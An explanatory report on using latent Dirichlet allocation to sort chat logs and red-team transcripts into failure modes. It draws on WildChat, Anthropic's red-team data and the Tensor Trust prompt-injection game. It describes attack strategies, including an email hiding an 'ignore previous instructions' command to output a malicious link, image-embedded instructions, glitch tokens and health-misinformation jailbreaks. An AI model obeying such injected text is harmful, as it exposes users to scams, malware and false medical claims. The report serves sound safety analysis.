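# Finding failure modes in chat logs and red-team transcripts with latent Dirichlet allocation

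## What is a failure mode, and why look for it by counting words?

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a statistical model that sorts words into "topics" based on which words tend to appear in the same texts. Analysts have long used models like this on articles and other ordinary documents. More recently, some have run LDA on transcripts of everyday chatbot conversations and deliberate attacks, hoping that a few of the topics would match faults in the chatbot. That hope is reasonable, but transcripts can resemble one another for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with what the chatbot did.

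Companies test a chatbot before releasing it, but mostly in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that measurement has to continue after release, though they say validated methods for doing it are still at an early stage. A released chatbot can produce more transcripts than anyone can read. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading samples from large collections because reading everything is impractical.

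A small sample of conversations can miss rare faults. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports a case-by-case coding of 194 conversations that found failures in 45 and sorted them into six types. The most common type, in which the model misread or reframed the request, had 15 cases. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would probably not appear in a sample of that size. A developer would like to start with hundreds of thousands of transcripts and end with a short list of recurring faults, each with examples.

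### What the records contain

A deployment log records conversations between a released model and its real users. A red-team transcript records a conversation in which a tester tries to make the model fail. Both consist mainly of turns in order, each labelled with its speaker. According to Dubois and colleagues, they typically also include timestamps, the model's name, the length of the exchange and sometimes a score for success or failure.

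WildChat is the best-known public deployment log. Its makers gave people free access to ChatGPT through applications on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, in return for permission to release their conversations without their names. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) count 1,039,785 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A little under half are in English. Of the 100,000 English conversations that Potts and Sudhof sampled, 63% had a single user turn.

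Each WildChat record also includes the time, the user's state and country, some browser details, automatic toxicity scores, and a hashed IP address, which is a scrambled network address that roughly identifies the person. No field records whether the conversation went well. The users are also not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later and larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that WildChat leans heavily towards skilled, frequent users. They also found bursts of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, which look more like a program's output than a person chatting.

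For Anthropic's 2022 red-team collection, by contrast, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). For each attack, a worker wrote a short description of the plan, then held a conversation, usually of one to four turns, choosing the more harmful of two replies at every turn. The worker then rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Between November 2021 and June 2022, the workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model in three sizes, although 17,739 of these were on a single model.

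The public records in the Anthropic collection include the transcript, the type and size of the model, an anonymous number for the tester, the tester's written plan and rating, and an automatic harmlessness score. They have no timestamps, whereas WildChat has dates but no such ratings. The Anthropic collection also has gaps. In informal tests, the company's own staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released data contain no successful attacks of that type, so no method of grouping the transcripts can find them.

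People often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the transcripts again. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Automatic evaluators also disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight of them on identical replies. For one model, Llama-3, the share of attacks counted as successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, compared with 5.0% by a human annotator's labels. Part of the spread arises because the evaluators define harm differently. The crudest one counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even an obvious joke.

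Even a flawless success flag would leave the developer's question open, since it records that something went wrong and is silent about what.

### Four things that similar transcripts can share

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a model's behaviour goes wrong. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, a system for automatically finding weaknesses, define it as a pattern of failures with a common mechanism or cause. They stress that it concerns how the model fails and not merely what the input is about, so transcripts that share only a subject, such as cooking, tax law or explosives, do not show a failure mode. Neither do transcripts that share only a prompt style (the wording, format or template of the request) or an attack strategy (the method a tester uses to make the model misbehave, such as role-play), though these similarities are easier to overlook.

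In one invented transcript, a user writes, "You are a world-class chef with thirty years of experience. Answer in exactly three bullet points. How do I stop rice from sticking?" The model replies with seven bullet points. In a second invented transcript, the user copies the same template, changes the chef to a gardener, and asks for a good book on pruning roses. The model keeps to three bullet points but recommends a book that does not exist. The two prompts are worded almost identically, but the model failed in unrelated ways, first by ignoring a limit on length and then by making something up.

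Suppose a user pastes in a numbered specification for a hiking checklist, with a maximum of fifty words, and gets a hundred and twenty. Another user types "hey can u do a poem abt my cat, 4 lines pls" and gets nine lines. These two transcripts share a failure mode but almost no vocabulary. The rice transcript belongs with them, but any method that groups transcripts by the wording of the prompts will put it with the roses.

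Attack strategy needs separating from failure too, and here Microsoft's experience helps. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the scheme with which the company's red team records its findings. It has five main parts:

- the system under test;
- the actor, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intent;
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning what the actor does;
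- the weakness in the system that makes the attack possible;
- the impact, meaning the harm that follows.

Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and output a malicious link. This instruction is the technique. The weakness is that language models often struggle to tell the system's instructions from the data they are handling. The impact might be stolen data or malware on the user's computer, depending on the link.

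The failure mode, in the sense used here, is the step between weakness and impact, where the assistant obeys text that it should only have summarised. Another trick could cause the same failure, and it would still be a failure if the link were dead. For example, two of Microsoft's case studies of real systems list almost the same weakness, insufficient safety training, for very different techniques. In one, the testers wrote malicious instructions on top of an image. In the other, they persuaded a model to run a scam by assuring it that nobody would be harmed. The image case also shows that the failure is distinct from the subject of the request, because the model usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers typed the request but often complied when they put it in the picture.

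In real collections, wording, subject, strategy and failure often occur together, which makes them hard to separate. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some crowdworkers, whose pay depended on how many conversations they completed, kept reusing one template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". Transcripts built on it share a wording, a kind of subject and, arguably, a strategy of presenting a request for an insult as a word puzzle. Those in which the model complied also share a failure, but the tester's messages look the same in those where it refused. An analyst who finds a tight group of these transcripts cannot tell from the grouping alone whether it reflects a fault in the model or a habit of a few testers.

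Published lists of failures do not always respect the distinction either. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label their 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it marked 62,557 as containing some failure. They sort the less visible failures into eight types. One is "the confidence trap", in which the model gives a wrong answer with complete assurance and the user accepts it. This is a failure mode. But the most common type is "the walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. That is the user's action, and although it may be a good symptom that the model went wrong, it does not identify the fault.

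### Why count words?

A keyword search is the obvious first tool, and it works if the analyst already knows which words to look for. Dubois and colleagues tried it on cybersecurity tests in which models had scored unexpectedly low. They suspected refusals, so they searched the models' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but when they read the results by hand, they noticed that models refused in varied language, especially across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

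In unsupervised grouping, a program groups texts by some measure of similarity, without a list of faults or labeled examples of them. A person then reads a few texts from each group and decides what, if anything, they have in common.

The simplest measure of similarity is shared vocabulary. The analyst first decides whether to treat a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation as one document. This matters because prompts alone contain no model behaviour to find. Software then splits each document into tokens, which are individual occurrences of words or word pieces, and counts them. LDA uses only these counts, called a bag of words, and ignores word order. "Ignore the list and print the rules" has seven tokens and six distinct words, with "the" occurring twice. "Ignore the rules and print the list" has the same bag of words, although it asks for something else.

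Counting words discards a lot of information, but it is fast and repeatable. An ordinary laptop can process 100,000 conversations in minutes. By contrast, Potts and Sudhof had three large language models tag conversations turn by turn with 63 signals before a further pass assigned the failure types. The same text also always yields the same counts, though fitting a topic model to them introduces some chance. Judgements are less consistent. When two of the leading models of early 2026 labelled raw WildChat transcripts directly, their agreement on the types of failure was only 0.52, on a kappa scale like the one above. Potts and Sudhof added the tagging step to address this, and it raised agreement to 0.81.

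Counting words also requires no list of tags. The reviewers of the Anthropic transcripts could choose from 20 tags, drawn partly from earlier lists of harms and partly from reading the 100 most harmful conversations, but "Other" was still a common choice. A method that requires no tags might, in principle, find what they had put under "Other".

Counting words misses any failure that leaves no trace in the vocabulary, and many leave none. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a set of hard tests for search tools, includes one built from WildChat conversations in which the model broke a formatting rule, silently dropped part of an instruction or converted something without good reason. These failures are hard to find because no particular word marks them. The long poem about the cat is also hard to find this way, since every word in it may suit a poem about a cat. Users' complaints would be useful evidence,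 but in 79% of the failures that Potts and Sudhof counted, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

People still propose topic models for this job. In *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic*, an article for the IEEE Computer Society, Prakash (2026) proposes running BERTopic on logs that contain the prompt, the reply, the time, the model version, the type of user and any existing safety flags. BERTopic, a newer topic model than LDA, turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. It then looks for clusters of texts, and uses word counts only at the end, to find the terms that characterise each cluster. The appeal is much the same as with LDA, because a reviewer can scan 20 topics instead of 10,000 log entries and watch which topics grow.

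Prakash demonstrates the method on 500 examples from ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations between users and AI systems, with equal numbers of benign, toxic and jailbreak examples (a jailbreak is an attempt to get round a model's safety rules). The article is too generous in calling the resulting clusters "failure modes", since a third of the examples were benign by design. The clusters also mix subjects, such as requests for self-harm, with attack strategies, such as attempted prompt injection, and both of these could appear even if the model refused every such request. Prakash also treats a spike in the privacy cluster as a spike in privacy leaks, although that cluster covers texts that discuss personal data as well as texts that disclose it.

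The article recommends comparing the clusters with the output of existing moderation filters. It also recommends having safety experts read a random sample from each cluster and record the failure mode and its severity, then measuring how much the experts agree. Only the expert review could distinguish a cluster of failures from a cluster of similar requests, and the 500-example demonstration does not include it.

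## How does LDA turn word counts into topics?

LDA starts from an imaginary account of how texts are written, in which a random process picks every word. This account is useful because software can work backwards from a set of texts, searching for topics that would plausibly have produced them.

### An imaginary way to write a prompt

The invented prompt "Write a short fantasy story about a dragon guarding a castle, in bullet points" has nine tokens after the common words "a", "about" and "in" are removed. In this example, the log it comes from has only two topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, meaning that every word in the log has a probability and these probabilities add up to 1. Topic 1 has high probabilities for "story", "dragon" and "castle". Topic 2 has high probabilities for "bullet", "points" and "table", so it concerns layout rather than subject matter.

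Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, the paper that introduced LDA for text, describe the process in roughly these steps:

1. Choose how many tokens the document will have.
2. Draw the document's topic shares, written θ (theta), from a Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each token, draw a topic at random according to those shares, then draw a word at random from that topic's list.

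If the shares are 75% for topic 1 and 25% for topic 2, each token has a three-in-four chance of coming from the fiction list. The output might be "castle bullet story dragon points write story short castle". This makes no sense as a sentence, but its bag of words looks a lot like the real prompt's, and LDA uses only the bag of words. Every document in the log draws on the same two lists, so documents differ only in their length, their shares and which words are randomly picked.

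*Probabilistic topic models* (Blei, 2012), a later review, explains the model's name. The topics are "latent" because nobody observes them, each document's topic shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, and the model uses those shares to allocate the document's words to topics.

Each draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a full set of shares, such as 75% and 25%, or 2% and 98%. In the usual version, a single number, α (alpha), controls how lopsided the draws tend to be. The probability density of a set of shares is proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power α − 1. When α is 1, that power is 0 and every split is equally likely. When α is below 1, the power is negative, so the density is highest where some of the shares are close to 0. With two topics, about 81% of draws give one topic more than 90% of the document when α is 0.1, compared with fewer than one draw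 in 100,000 when α is 10.

*Probabilistic Topic Models*, a textbook chapter by Steyvers and Griffiths, interprets α as the number of imaginary tokens from each topic that a document contains before anyone looks at its words. An α of 0.1 is a tenth of a token per topic, which even a short prompt easily outweighs.

Most versions of LDA also draw the topics from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter, β (beta), acts as an imaginary count of each word in each topic. Blei and colleagues added this because a new document is very likely to contain a word that the earlier ones lacked. Without the imaginary counts, that word would have a probability of zero, and so would the whole document. *PRISM-GEP* (2026), a paper that applies topic models to gene activity in single cells, points out that β originally stood for the word lists themselves, as it does in the 2003 paper. Software based on the sampling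 method described below uses β for the Dirichlet parameter, as this report does.

### Several topics in one document

A simpler model would assign each document to a single topic, whereas LDA lets a document mix several. Writing down the probability that each model gives a document helps show what LDA gains from the mixing.

Let φₖ(w) be the probability of word w in topic k. Suppose that "story" makes up 0.6% of topic 1 and 0.075% of topic 2. If the document's shares are 75% and 25%, the probability that any given token is "story" is 0.75 × 0.006 + 0.25 × 0.00075, or about 0.0047. Doing the same for all nine tokens and multiplying the results gives the probability of the document for those particular shares. Since nobody knows the shares, LDA averages over all possible sets of them, weighted by the Dirichlet distribution:

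p(document) = ∫ p(θ) ∏ₙ [ ∑ₖ θₖ φₖ(wₙ) ] dθ

The sum runs over topics, the product runs over tokens, and the integral does the averaging. The one-topic-per-document model, which statisticians call a mixture of unigrams, has a different formula:

p(document) = ∑ₖ p(k) ∏ₙ φₖ(wₙ)

The sum is now outside the product, so a single topic has to supply all nine words. The model must either assign the dragon prompt to the fiction topic, where "bullet" and "points" are improbable, or have a separate topic for each combination, such as fiction in bullet points or recipes in bullet points. LDA can instead use one layout topic for fiction, recipes and tax advice. This is a large part of its appeal for finding failures. For example, the vocabulary of refusals could in principle form one topic shared across every subject on which the chat model refuses.

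Blei and colleagues compared the models on 16,333 Associated Press newswire articles, holding back a tenth for testing. They scored each model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Without correction, the model that gives each article a single topic had a perplexity of 22,266 with two topics and about 2 × 10¹⁵⁰ with 100. Perplexity rose so sharply because a new article would probably contain at least one word that no training article assigned to the same topic had used. A correction similar to β prevents this, but LDA still predicted the articles better than the corrected model. LDA's advantage may well be smaller on a log of one-line questions, because many prompts are too short to mix several subjects as news articles can.

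The Dirichlet distribution also lets LDA estimate the topic shares of a new document without refitting the topics, which matters for a deployment log that grows every minute. Thomas Hofmann's 1999 model also mixed topics within documents, but it estimated each document's shares as separate numbers, without assuming that they came from a common distribution. The number of quantities to estimate therefore grew with the number of documents, and the model had no natural way to handle a new one.

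Geneticists had already developed much the same model. Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly (2000), in *Inference of Population Structure Using Multilocus Genotype Data*, wanted to trace individuals' ancestry from their DNA. Individuals correspond to documents, each copy of a gene variant to a token, and ancestral populations to topics, since each population has its own variant frequencies. They began with a model in which every individual comes from one population, then allowed for mixed ancestry by drawing each individual's ancestry proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. They noted that the mixed model turns into the simple one as α approaches 0. The same holds for text, so an analyst with very short prompts can set a small α and get something close to one topic per prompt. Looking back, Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, describes partial membership in several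 groups as the 2000 paper's main contribution.

In a mixed genetic sample, some variants occur together more often than chance would allow. The model of Pritchard and colleagues accounts for this by introducing populations, within each of which the variants are independent. This is a good explanation only if the variants occur together because of shared ancestry. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome also tend to be inherited together, whatever the population, so the method assumes that the markers are not closely linked. LDA has a similar problem with chat logs, because the words of a copied template always occur together and the model can account for this only with topics.

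### Running the process backwards

A real log contains the words but not the topics, the shares or the topic behind each token. In principle, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of any assignment of tokens to topics. This probability is the joint probability of that assignment and the observed words, divided by the sum of the joint probabilities for all possible assignments. That sum has too many terms to add up directly, because even ten prompts of nine tokens each, with two topics, have 2⁹⁰ possible assignments, or more than 10²⁷.

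Griffiths and Steyvers, in *Finding scientific topics* (2004), got round this with collapsed Gibbs sampling, which never computes the total. The software begins by giving every token a topic more or less at random. It then goes through the log one token at a time. It takes the token out of the counts, works out a weight for each topic, draws a new topic with probability in proportion to the weights, and puts the token back into the counts under that topic. For a token of word w in document d, the weight of topic k is

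(n_dk + α) × (n_kw + β) / (n_k + Vβ)

Here n_dk is the number of other tokens in the document that are currently in topic k. Across the whole log, n_kw is the number of other tokens of the word w in topic k, and n_k is the total number of other tokens in topic k. V is the number of distinct words in the vocabulary. The first factor measures how common the topic is in this document, and the rest measures how common the word is in this topic.

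The method is called "collapsed" because it averages over all possible values of θ and the word lists instead of estimating them along the way, so neither appears in the formula. The Dirichlet distribution lets us compute both averages exactly. Most of the remaining terms cancel because they are the same whichever topic the token goes to. The document's length is one of these terms, so the first factor has no denominator. *Integrating Out Multinomial Parameters in Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Naive Bayes* (Carpenter, 2010) works through the algebra line by line.

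Now suppose that the sampler has reached "story" in the dragon prompt. Of the other eight tokens, six currently belong to topic 1 ("write", "short", "fantasy", "dragon", "guarding" and "castle") and two to topic 2 ("bullet" and "points"). Leaving out the current token, "story" accounts for 30 of topic 1's 5,000 tokens and 3 of topic 2's 4,000. The vocabulary has 1,000 words, α is 0.1 and β is 0.01, so Vβ is 10. The weights are:

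- Topic 1: (6 + 0.1) × (30 + 0.01) / (5,000 + 10) ≈ 0.0365
- Topic 2: (2 + 0.1) × (3 + 0.01) / (4,000 + 10) ≈ 0.0016

Topic 1's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights, or about 0.96. The software draws the topic at random using these probabilities, so "story" would go to topic 2 about one time in 24.

Both factors favour topic 1 here. "Story" is about eight times as common in topic 1 as in topic 2, and the rest of the prompt favours topic 1 by almost three to one. But if all eight other tokens belonged to topic 2, the probability of topic 1 would fall to about 0.09, even though "story" is mainly a topic 1 word. So LDA can put the same word in different topics in different documents, which is how it handles words with more than one meaning.

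Each draw also changes the counts used in later draws. Once "story" is assigned to topic 1, the other words in this prompt are slightly more likely to be assigned there, and so is "story" in every other prompt. Chance imbalances in the starting arrangement can grow this way until words that appear in the same documents mostly have the same topic. Griffiths and Steyvers describe the arrangements the method favours as a compromise between few topics per document and few words per topic. The easiest way to get both is to put words that often appear in the same documents into the same topic.

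Steyvers and Griffiths demonstrate this with 16 artificial documents and a vocabulary of five words. They generated the documents from two topics, one giving a probability of a third each to "money", "loan" and "bank", and the other giving a third each to "river", "stream" and "bank". After 64 passes through the data, the sampler's estimates for the first topic were 0.32 for "money", 0.29 for "loan" and 0.39 for "bank". Its estimates for the second were 0.25 for "river", 0.40 for "stream" and 0.35 for "bank". These estimates are fairly close for so little text, and "bank" correctly has a high probability in both topics. But because the documents were generated by the process LDA assumes, the test shows only that the sampler works when that assumption is true, not that it is true of chat logs.

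The early passes still reflect the random start, so analysts discard them. From a later pass, they can estimate a document's topic shares by adding α to each topic's count and dividing by the new total. If "story" ends up in topic 1, the dragon prompt has seven tokens in topic 1 and two in topic 2, so its estimated share for topic 1 is (7 + 0.1) / (9 + 0.2), or 77%. If "story" went to topic 2 instead, the share would be 66%. Because a single draw can change a short document's shares this much, Steyvers and Griffiths advise averaging over several samples when comparing short documents by their topic shares.

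Blei and colleagues had used a different method, variational inference, which replaces the random draws with optimisation. The software sets up a simpler distribution, in which the shares and the topic of each token are independent, and adjusts it to be as close as possible to the true one. It might count "story" as 0.96 of a token in topic 1 and 0.04 in topic 2, rather than moving it wholly into one topic. It uses these fractions to update the document's shares and the word lists, uses those to update the fractions, and repeats until little changes. The answer may depend on the starting point, but runs from the same starting point always give the same answer.

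Griffiths and Steyvers tested both methods on 2,000 artificial images they had built from ten known topics. Both methods recovered the topics, and Gibbs sampling needed less computation, but the two researchers cautioned that the results might differ for large collections of real text. According to Blei, a later version of variational inference can handle millions of documents and even a continuous stream of text. That makes it a natural choice for a large deployment log.

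### What comes out, and what the analyst puts in

The software outputs K word lists, one for each topic, and the topic shares for each document. It identifies topics only by arbitrary numbers, so someone has to name each topic after reading its most probable words and preferably some of the documents too.

It is easy to misname a topic by looking only at its top words. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to about 16,000 Associated Press articles and printed the top words of four of them, under the names "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". The "Education" list starts with "school", "students", "schools", "education" and "teachers". Further down, it has "Haiti", along with "Manigat" and "Namphy", the surnames of two men who were presidents of Haiti in 1988. Perhaps LDA combined the two subjects because they share words such as "president" and "state", but the name covers only the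 first. Someone who calls a topic from a red-team collection "refusals" because its list starts with "sorry", "unable" and "request" could also miss a second subject further down.

The 2003 paper also reports that, in an article about a donation from the William Randolph Hearst Foundation, the model spread the words of the foundation's name over several topics. LDA treats the name as four separate tokens, although a reader would take it as a single unit.

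In a footnote, Blei and colleagues write that they call the hidden variables "topics" to take advantage of intuitions about text, but make "no epistemological claims" about them beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions on sets of words. Blei later added that the name "topic model" was retrospective. The word lists happened to look like topics in almost any collection, which he attributed to how the statistics of language interact with LDA's assumptions. The mathematics doesn't require a topic to correspond to a subject, let alone a failure mode.

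The analyst also makes several choices before running the software, starting with which words to count. A usual step is to remove stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". Blei and colleagues removed 50 of them in their prediction tests and, for the news articles, also dropped every word that occurred only once. Stop words are mostly noise in news, but they can be evidence in a chat log. Many standard lists include "I", "cannot", "with" and "that", so they would reduce the refusal "I cannot help with that" to the single token "help", which an obliging reply would also contain.

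The analyst must also choose K, often by comparing several values. *Text mining for identifying topics in the literatures about adolescent substance use*, an analysis of research abstracts, compared LDA results for 5, 20 and 50 topics. It used an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, as in the dragon example, because small values make the lists and shares sparser and easier to interpret.

Steyvers and Griffiths report that quite different values, an α of 50 divided by K and a β of 0.01, worked well on many text collections. With 20 topics, α is 2.5, which adds 50 imaginary tokens to every document. If all nine tokens of a prompt belonged to one topic, that topic's estimated share would be only (9 + 2.5) / (9 + 50), or 19%. With an α of 0.1, it would be 83%. The passages from educational texts that Steyvers and Griffiths used as their main example averaged about 150 tokens, so the imaginary tokens distorted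 the shares less. An analyst who applies this rule to a log of short prompts will get shares that look almost the same for every document.

β matters too, because it affects how fine the topics are. For scientific papers, Griffiths and Steyvers expect a large β to produce a small number of topics, perhaps at the level of whole disciplines, and a small β to produce more topics on specific areas of research. In a chat log, the same setting could decide whether invented book titles get a topic of their own or disappear into a general one about reading.

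### Exchangeability

LDA assumes that order doesn't matter, a property formally called exchangeability. Items are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Blei and colleagues assume this about the words within a document and also about the documents within a collection, though they remark that people state the second assumption less often. Shuffling the words within every prompt in a log, and then shuffling all the conversations from two years of use, would not change the probability LDA gives the log.

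Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone takes out a coin at random and tosses it twice. Heads then tails has the same probability as tails then heads, 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the probability of two heads is 0.41, and it would be 0.25 if they were. If the first toss is heads, the coin is probably the one that favours heads, so the chance of heads on the second toss rises from 50% to 82%. The tosses would be independent only for someone who knew which coin it was.

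Bruno de Finetti proved that any exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity at random, like the choice of coin, and then drawn every item independently given that quantity. In LDA, the hidden quantity is θ, the document's topic shares. The tokens are independent once θ is fixed, but LDA can find topics only because they carry information about one another while θ is unknown. For example, seeing "dragon" in a prompt raises the probability of "castle".

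De Finetti's theorem therefore gives a reason for LDA's general shape. If the topics behind a document's words are exchangeable, some hidden set of shares can account for them. The theorem does not require the shares to follow a Dirichlet distribution, which Blei and colleagues chose largely for convenience, and it does not guarantee that the shares correspond to anything in the world. It also does not show that exchangeability is a good assumption about language. In their 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues call the assumption a major simplification and defend it mainly by arguing that it leads to efficient computation. They suggest relaxing it, for instance by arranging the topics in a time series.

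The table below sets this and LDA's other assumptions against the features of chat logs and red-team transcripts that put them under strain.

| What LDA assumes | What strains it in the logs |
|---|---|
| The order of words in a document does not matter | Instructions depend on word order, and speakers take turns |
| Given the shares and topics, each token is a separate draw | A word that has appeared once tends to appear again (burstiness) |
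| Given the topics, documents have no connection with one another | The same users return, and people copy prompts and templates |
| One fixed set of topics serves the whole collection | Users, attacks and the model itself change over time |
| The analyst can set K in advance | Nobody knows beforehand how many kinds of failure there are |
| Topics are the only reason that words occur together | Prompt style and attack strategy also bring words together |

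## What has LDA found in real chat logs and red-team transcripts?

Researchers have run LDA mainly to identify the topics people discuss with chatbots and the methods they use in attack prompts. Hardly anyone seems to have used it directly to sort transcripts by how the model failed. The attack studies come closest because they started from successful attacks, each of which involved some kind of model failure.

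### Attacks that worked

In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) studied an online game in which players robbed one another's accounts at an imaginary bank. A mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo guarded every account. Each owner wrote instructions for the model and chose a secret access code, and the model was supposed to output "access granted" only if someone entered that code. Attackers, who could see neither the instructions nor the code, typed messages to try to make the model reveal the code or let them in without it. If they succeeded, they stole part of the owner's money.

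Players made 126,808 attacks, using 69,906 distinct texts. Toyer and colleagues picked out 3,912 distinct attacks that seemed to have succeeded. For 2,326 of these, the model printed the access code or the attacker entered it correctly straight afterwards. The other 1,586 opened an account without containing its code, and players had used each of them against more than one account. The researchers required this repeated use because they assumed that an attack used against only one account would not work on others. Each document was the text of one attack, without the model's reply.

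The researchers chose LDA because it lets a document mix topics, and players often built attacks from several parts. One phrase might get the model to ignore the owner's instructions, while another might make it print a particular string.

Splitting the attacks into tokens was harder than it is for news articles. Word-based software worked badly on the blocks of symbols in many attacks, and OpenAI's own tokeniser often led to clusters defined mainly by punctuation, such as quotation marks. Toyer and colleagues therefore trained their own tokeniser on the attacks, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. It used byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. A string of symbols that recurs often in the attacks can become a single token this way, which probably helps explain why some of the topics consist of odd strings.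 The researchers kept changing the tokens until the clusters made sense to them, so their judgement influenced which topics the model produced.

Toyer and colleagues set LDA to find 100 topics but report 41, probably because they kept only topics with more than ten attacks, though they do not state this explanation. An attack counted towards a topic if it passed a threshold of 0.5, which presumably means that the topic made up at least half of the attack. For each topic, the researchers read the leading words and ten randomly chosen attacks, then described the strategy. Across 41 topics, that would be 410 attacks, or about a tenth of the collection. They dropped topics without a coherent strategy and merged similar ones, which left 16.

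The table below gives the number of attacks in each of the 16. It also sorts them into three kinds, a division that Toyer and colleagues do not make.

| What the topic picks out | Topics, with the number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Surface form of the text | No spaces between words (29); text in binary code (22) |
| Attack strategy | Asking or ordering directly (374); dictating how the reply begins (221); suggesting that the earlier text was ambiguous or wrong (193); changing the instructions (161); asking for code or a manual (126); role-play as a door with a new access code (109); asking for a poem, rap or story (52); typing a phrase that merely describes a correct code (51); asking the model to run code (35); asking it to confirm that it has understood (31); giving examples of the desired answer (26); other role-play (22) |
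| Weakness of the model | Repeated characters at the start (304); a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly (83) |

Twelve of the 16 are strategies, and many of these are ways of getting the model to make the same mistake. Toyer and colleagues describe a general failure in which GPT-3.5 Turbo let a user's instructions override the system's. An attacker can exploit this by asking directly, announcing new instructions, or claiming that the earlier ones were a mistake. A developer who wanted to fix this failure would find it spread across much of the table.

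The two topics in the last row come closer to revealing a fault in the model, but LDA found only a rare token and some runs of repeated characters. The researchers needed other evidence to connect these with a fault. The token was already on a published list of "glitch" tokens, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat verbatim, and players discovered that including it often made the model ignore the owner's instructions. A Twitter post had shown that the repeated characters could make the model produce random web text. An analyst who didn't know this might well have dropped both topics as junk.

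Because the documents contained only the attackers' words, the same 3,912 texts would give the same topics whichever model received them, so the topics cannot show where models differ. Other models failed at different rates in a test that Toyer and colleagues built from 775 pairs of an attack and a defence, in which the attacker tries to get in without the code. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 18% of these attacks and GPT-4 resisted 84%, though the gap is somewhat exaggerated because GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of three models the researchers used to select attacks that worked.

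The counts in the table add up to 1,839, or 47% of the attacks. The others presumably belonged to topics that the researchers dropped, to topics with ten attacks or fewer, or to no topic at all. For example, an attack that was 40% one topic and 30% each of two others would not pass the threshold for any of them. Except in an exact tie, an attack can count toward at most one topic, even though the researchers chose LDA because attacks combine strategies.

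The sample attack that Toyer and colleagues print for the topic about ambiguous text also asks for an answer in a programming language and dictates the first words of the reply, both of which are separate topics in their table. They call their counts "very rough estimates". The list is decent evidence that players used each strategy, but weak evidence of how common each one was.

### How strategies spread through the game

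Toyer and colleagues also plotted the eight largest topics week by week over nine weeks. At first, most players asked or ordered the model to let them in. Later they took up the role-play about the door, and towards the end they switched to the rare token.

The researchers report using a single version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the weakness to the rare token was presumably there from the first week, before most players knew about it. In a deployment log, a curve like this could easily be mistaken for a new fault in the model.

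The game also made copying easy by showing each player a history of all the attacks on their account. Toyer and colleagues expected players to use this history to improve their defences and to reuse the successful attacks on other people. Strategies therefore tended to spread until most active accounts could resist them, which produced the waves in the plot. Players also combined pieces of several successful attacks into stronger ones. So the size of a topic in a given week depended on how many players had seen the trick and how many accounts were still vulnerable to it, as well as on how badly the model handled it.

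Other game rules may also have shaped the topics. Soon after the launch, top players kept reusing attacks against lower-ranked accounts with weak defences, so Toyer and colleagues restricted what a player could type when attacking someone of lower rank. Some restrictions banned vowels, for example, and others allowed only standard English words and punctuation. An attack written in binary contains no vowels, so the vowel ban may partly explain the binary topic. If so, the topic reflects the game's design at least as much as the model's ability to read binary.

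### When one model writes all the attacks

*An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (Hussain, Zhao and Vincent, 2025) studied a much smaller collection, 109 prompts that had made a model produce health misinformation. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts in batches of ten. The researchers tested each batch in a separate session, returned the failures to GPT-3.5 for another attempt, and continued until at least 100 prompts worked. Each prompt promotes one of three false claims: that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox (37 prompts), that colloidal silver is safe for babies and for pregnant or breastfeeding women (36), or that the COVID-19 pandemic was a hoax (36).

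Hussain and colleagues fitted LDA with between 2 and 10 topics and kept the version with the lowest log-perplexity. They report nine types of attack, but their table of leading words has ten topics. They seem to have merged two topics about political control into one type. If so, the final model had 10 topics, the most they tried, and a wider search might have chosen even more for only 109 prompts.

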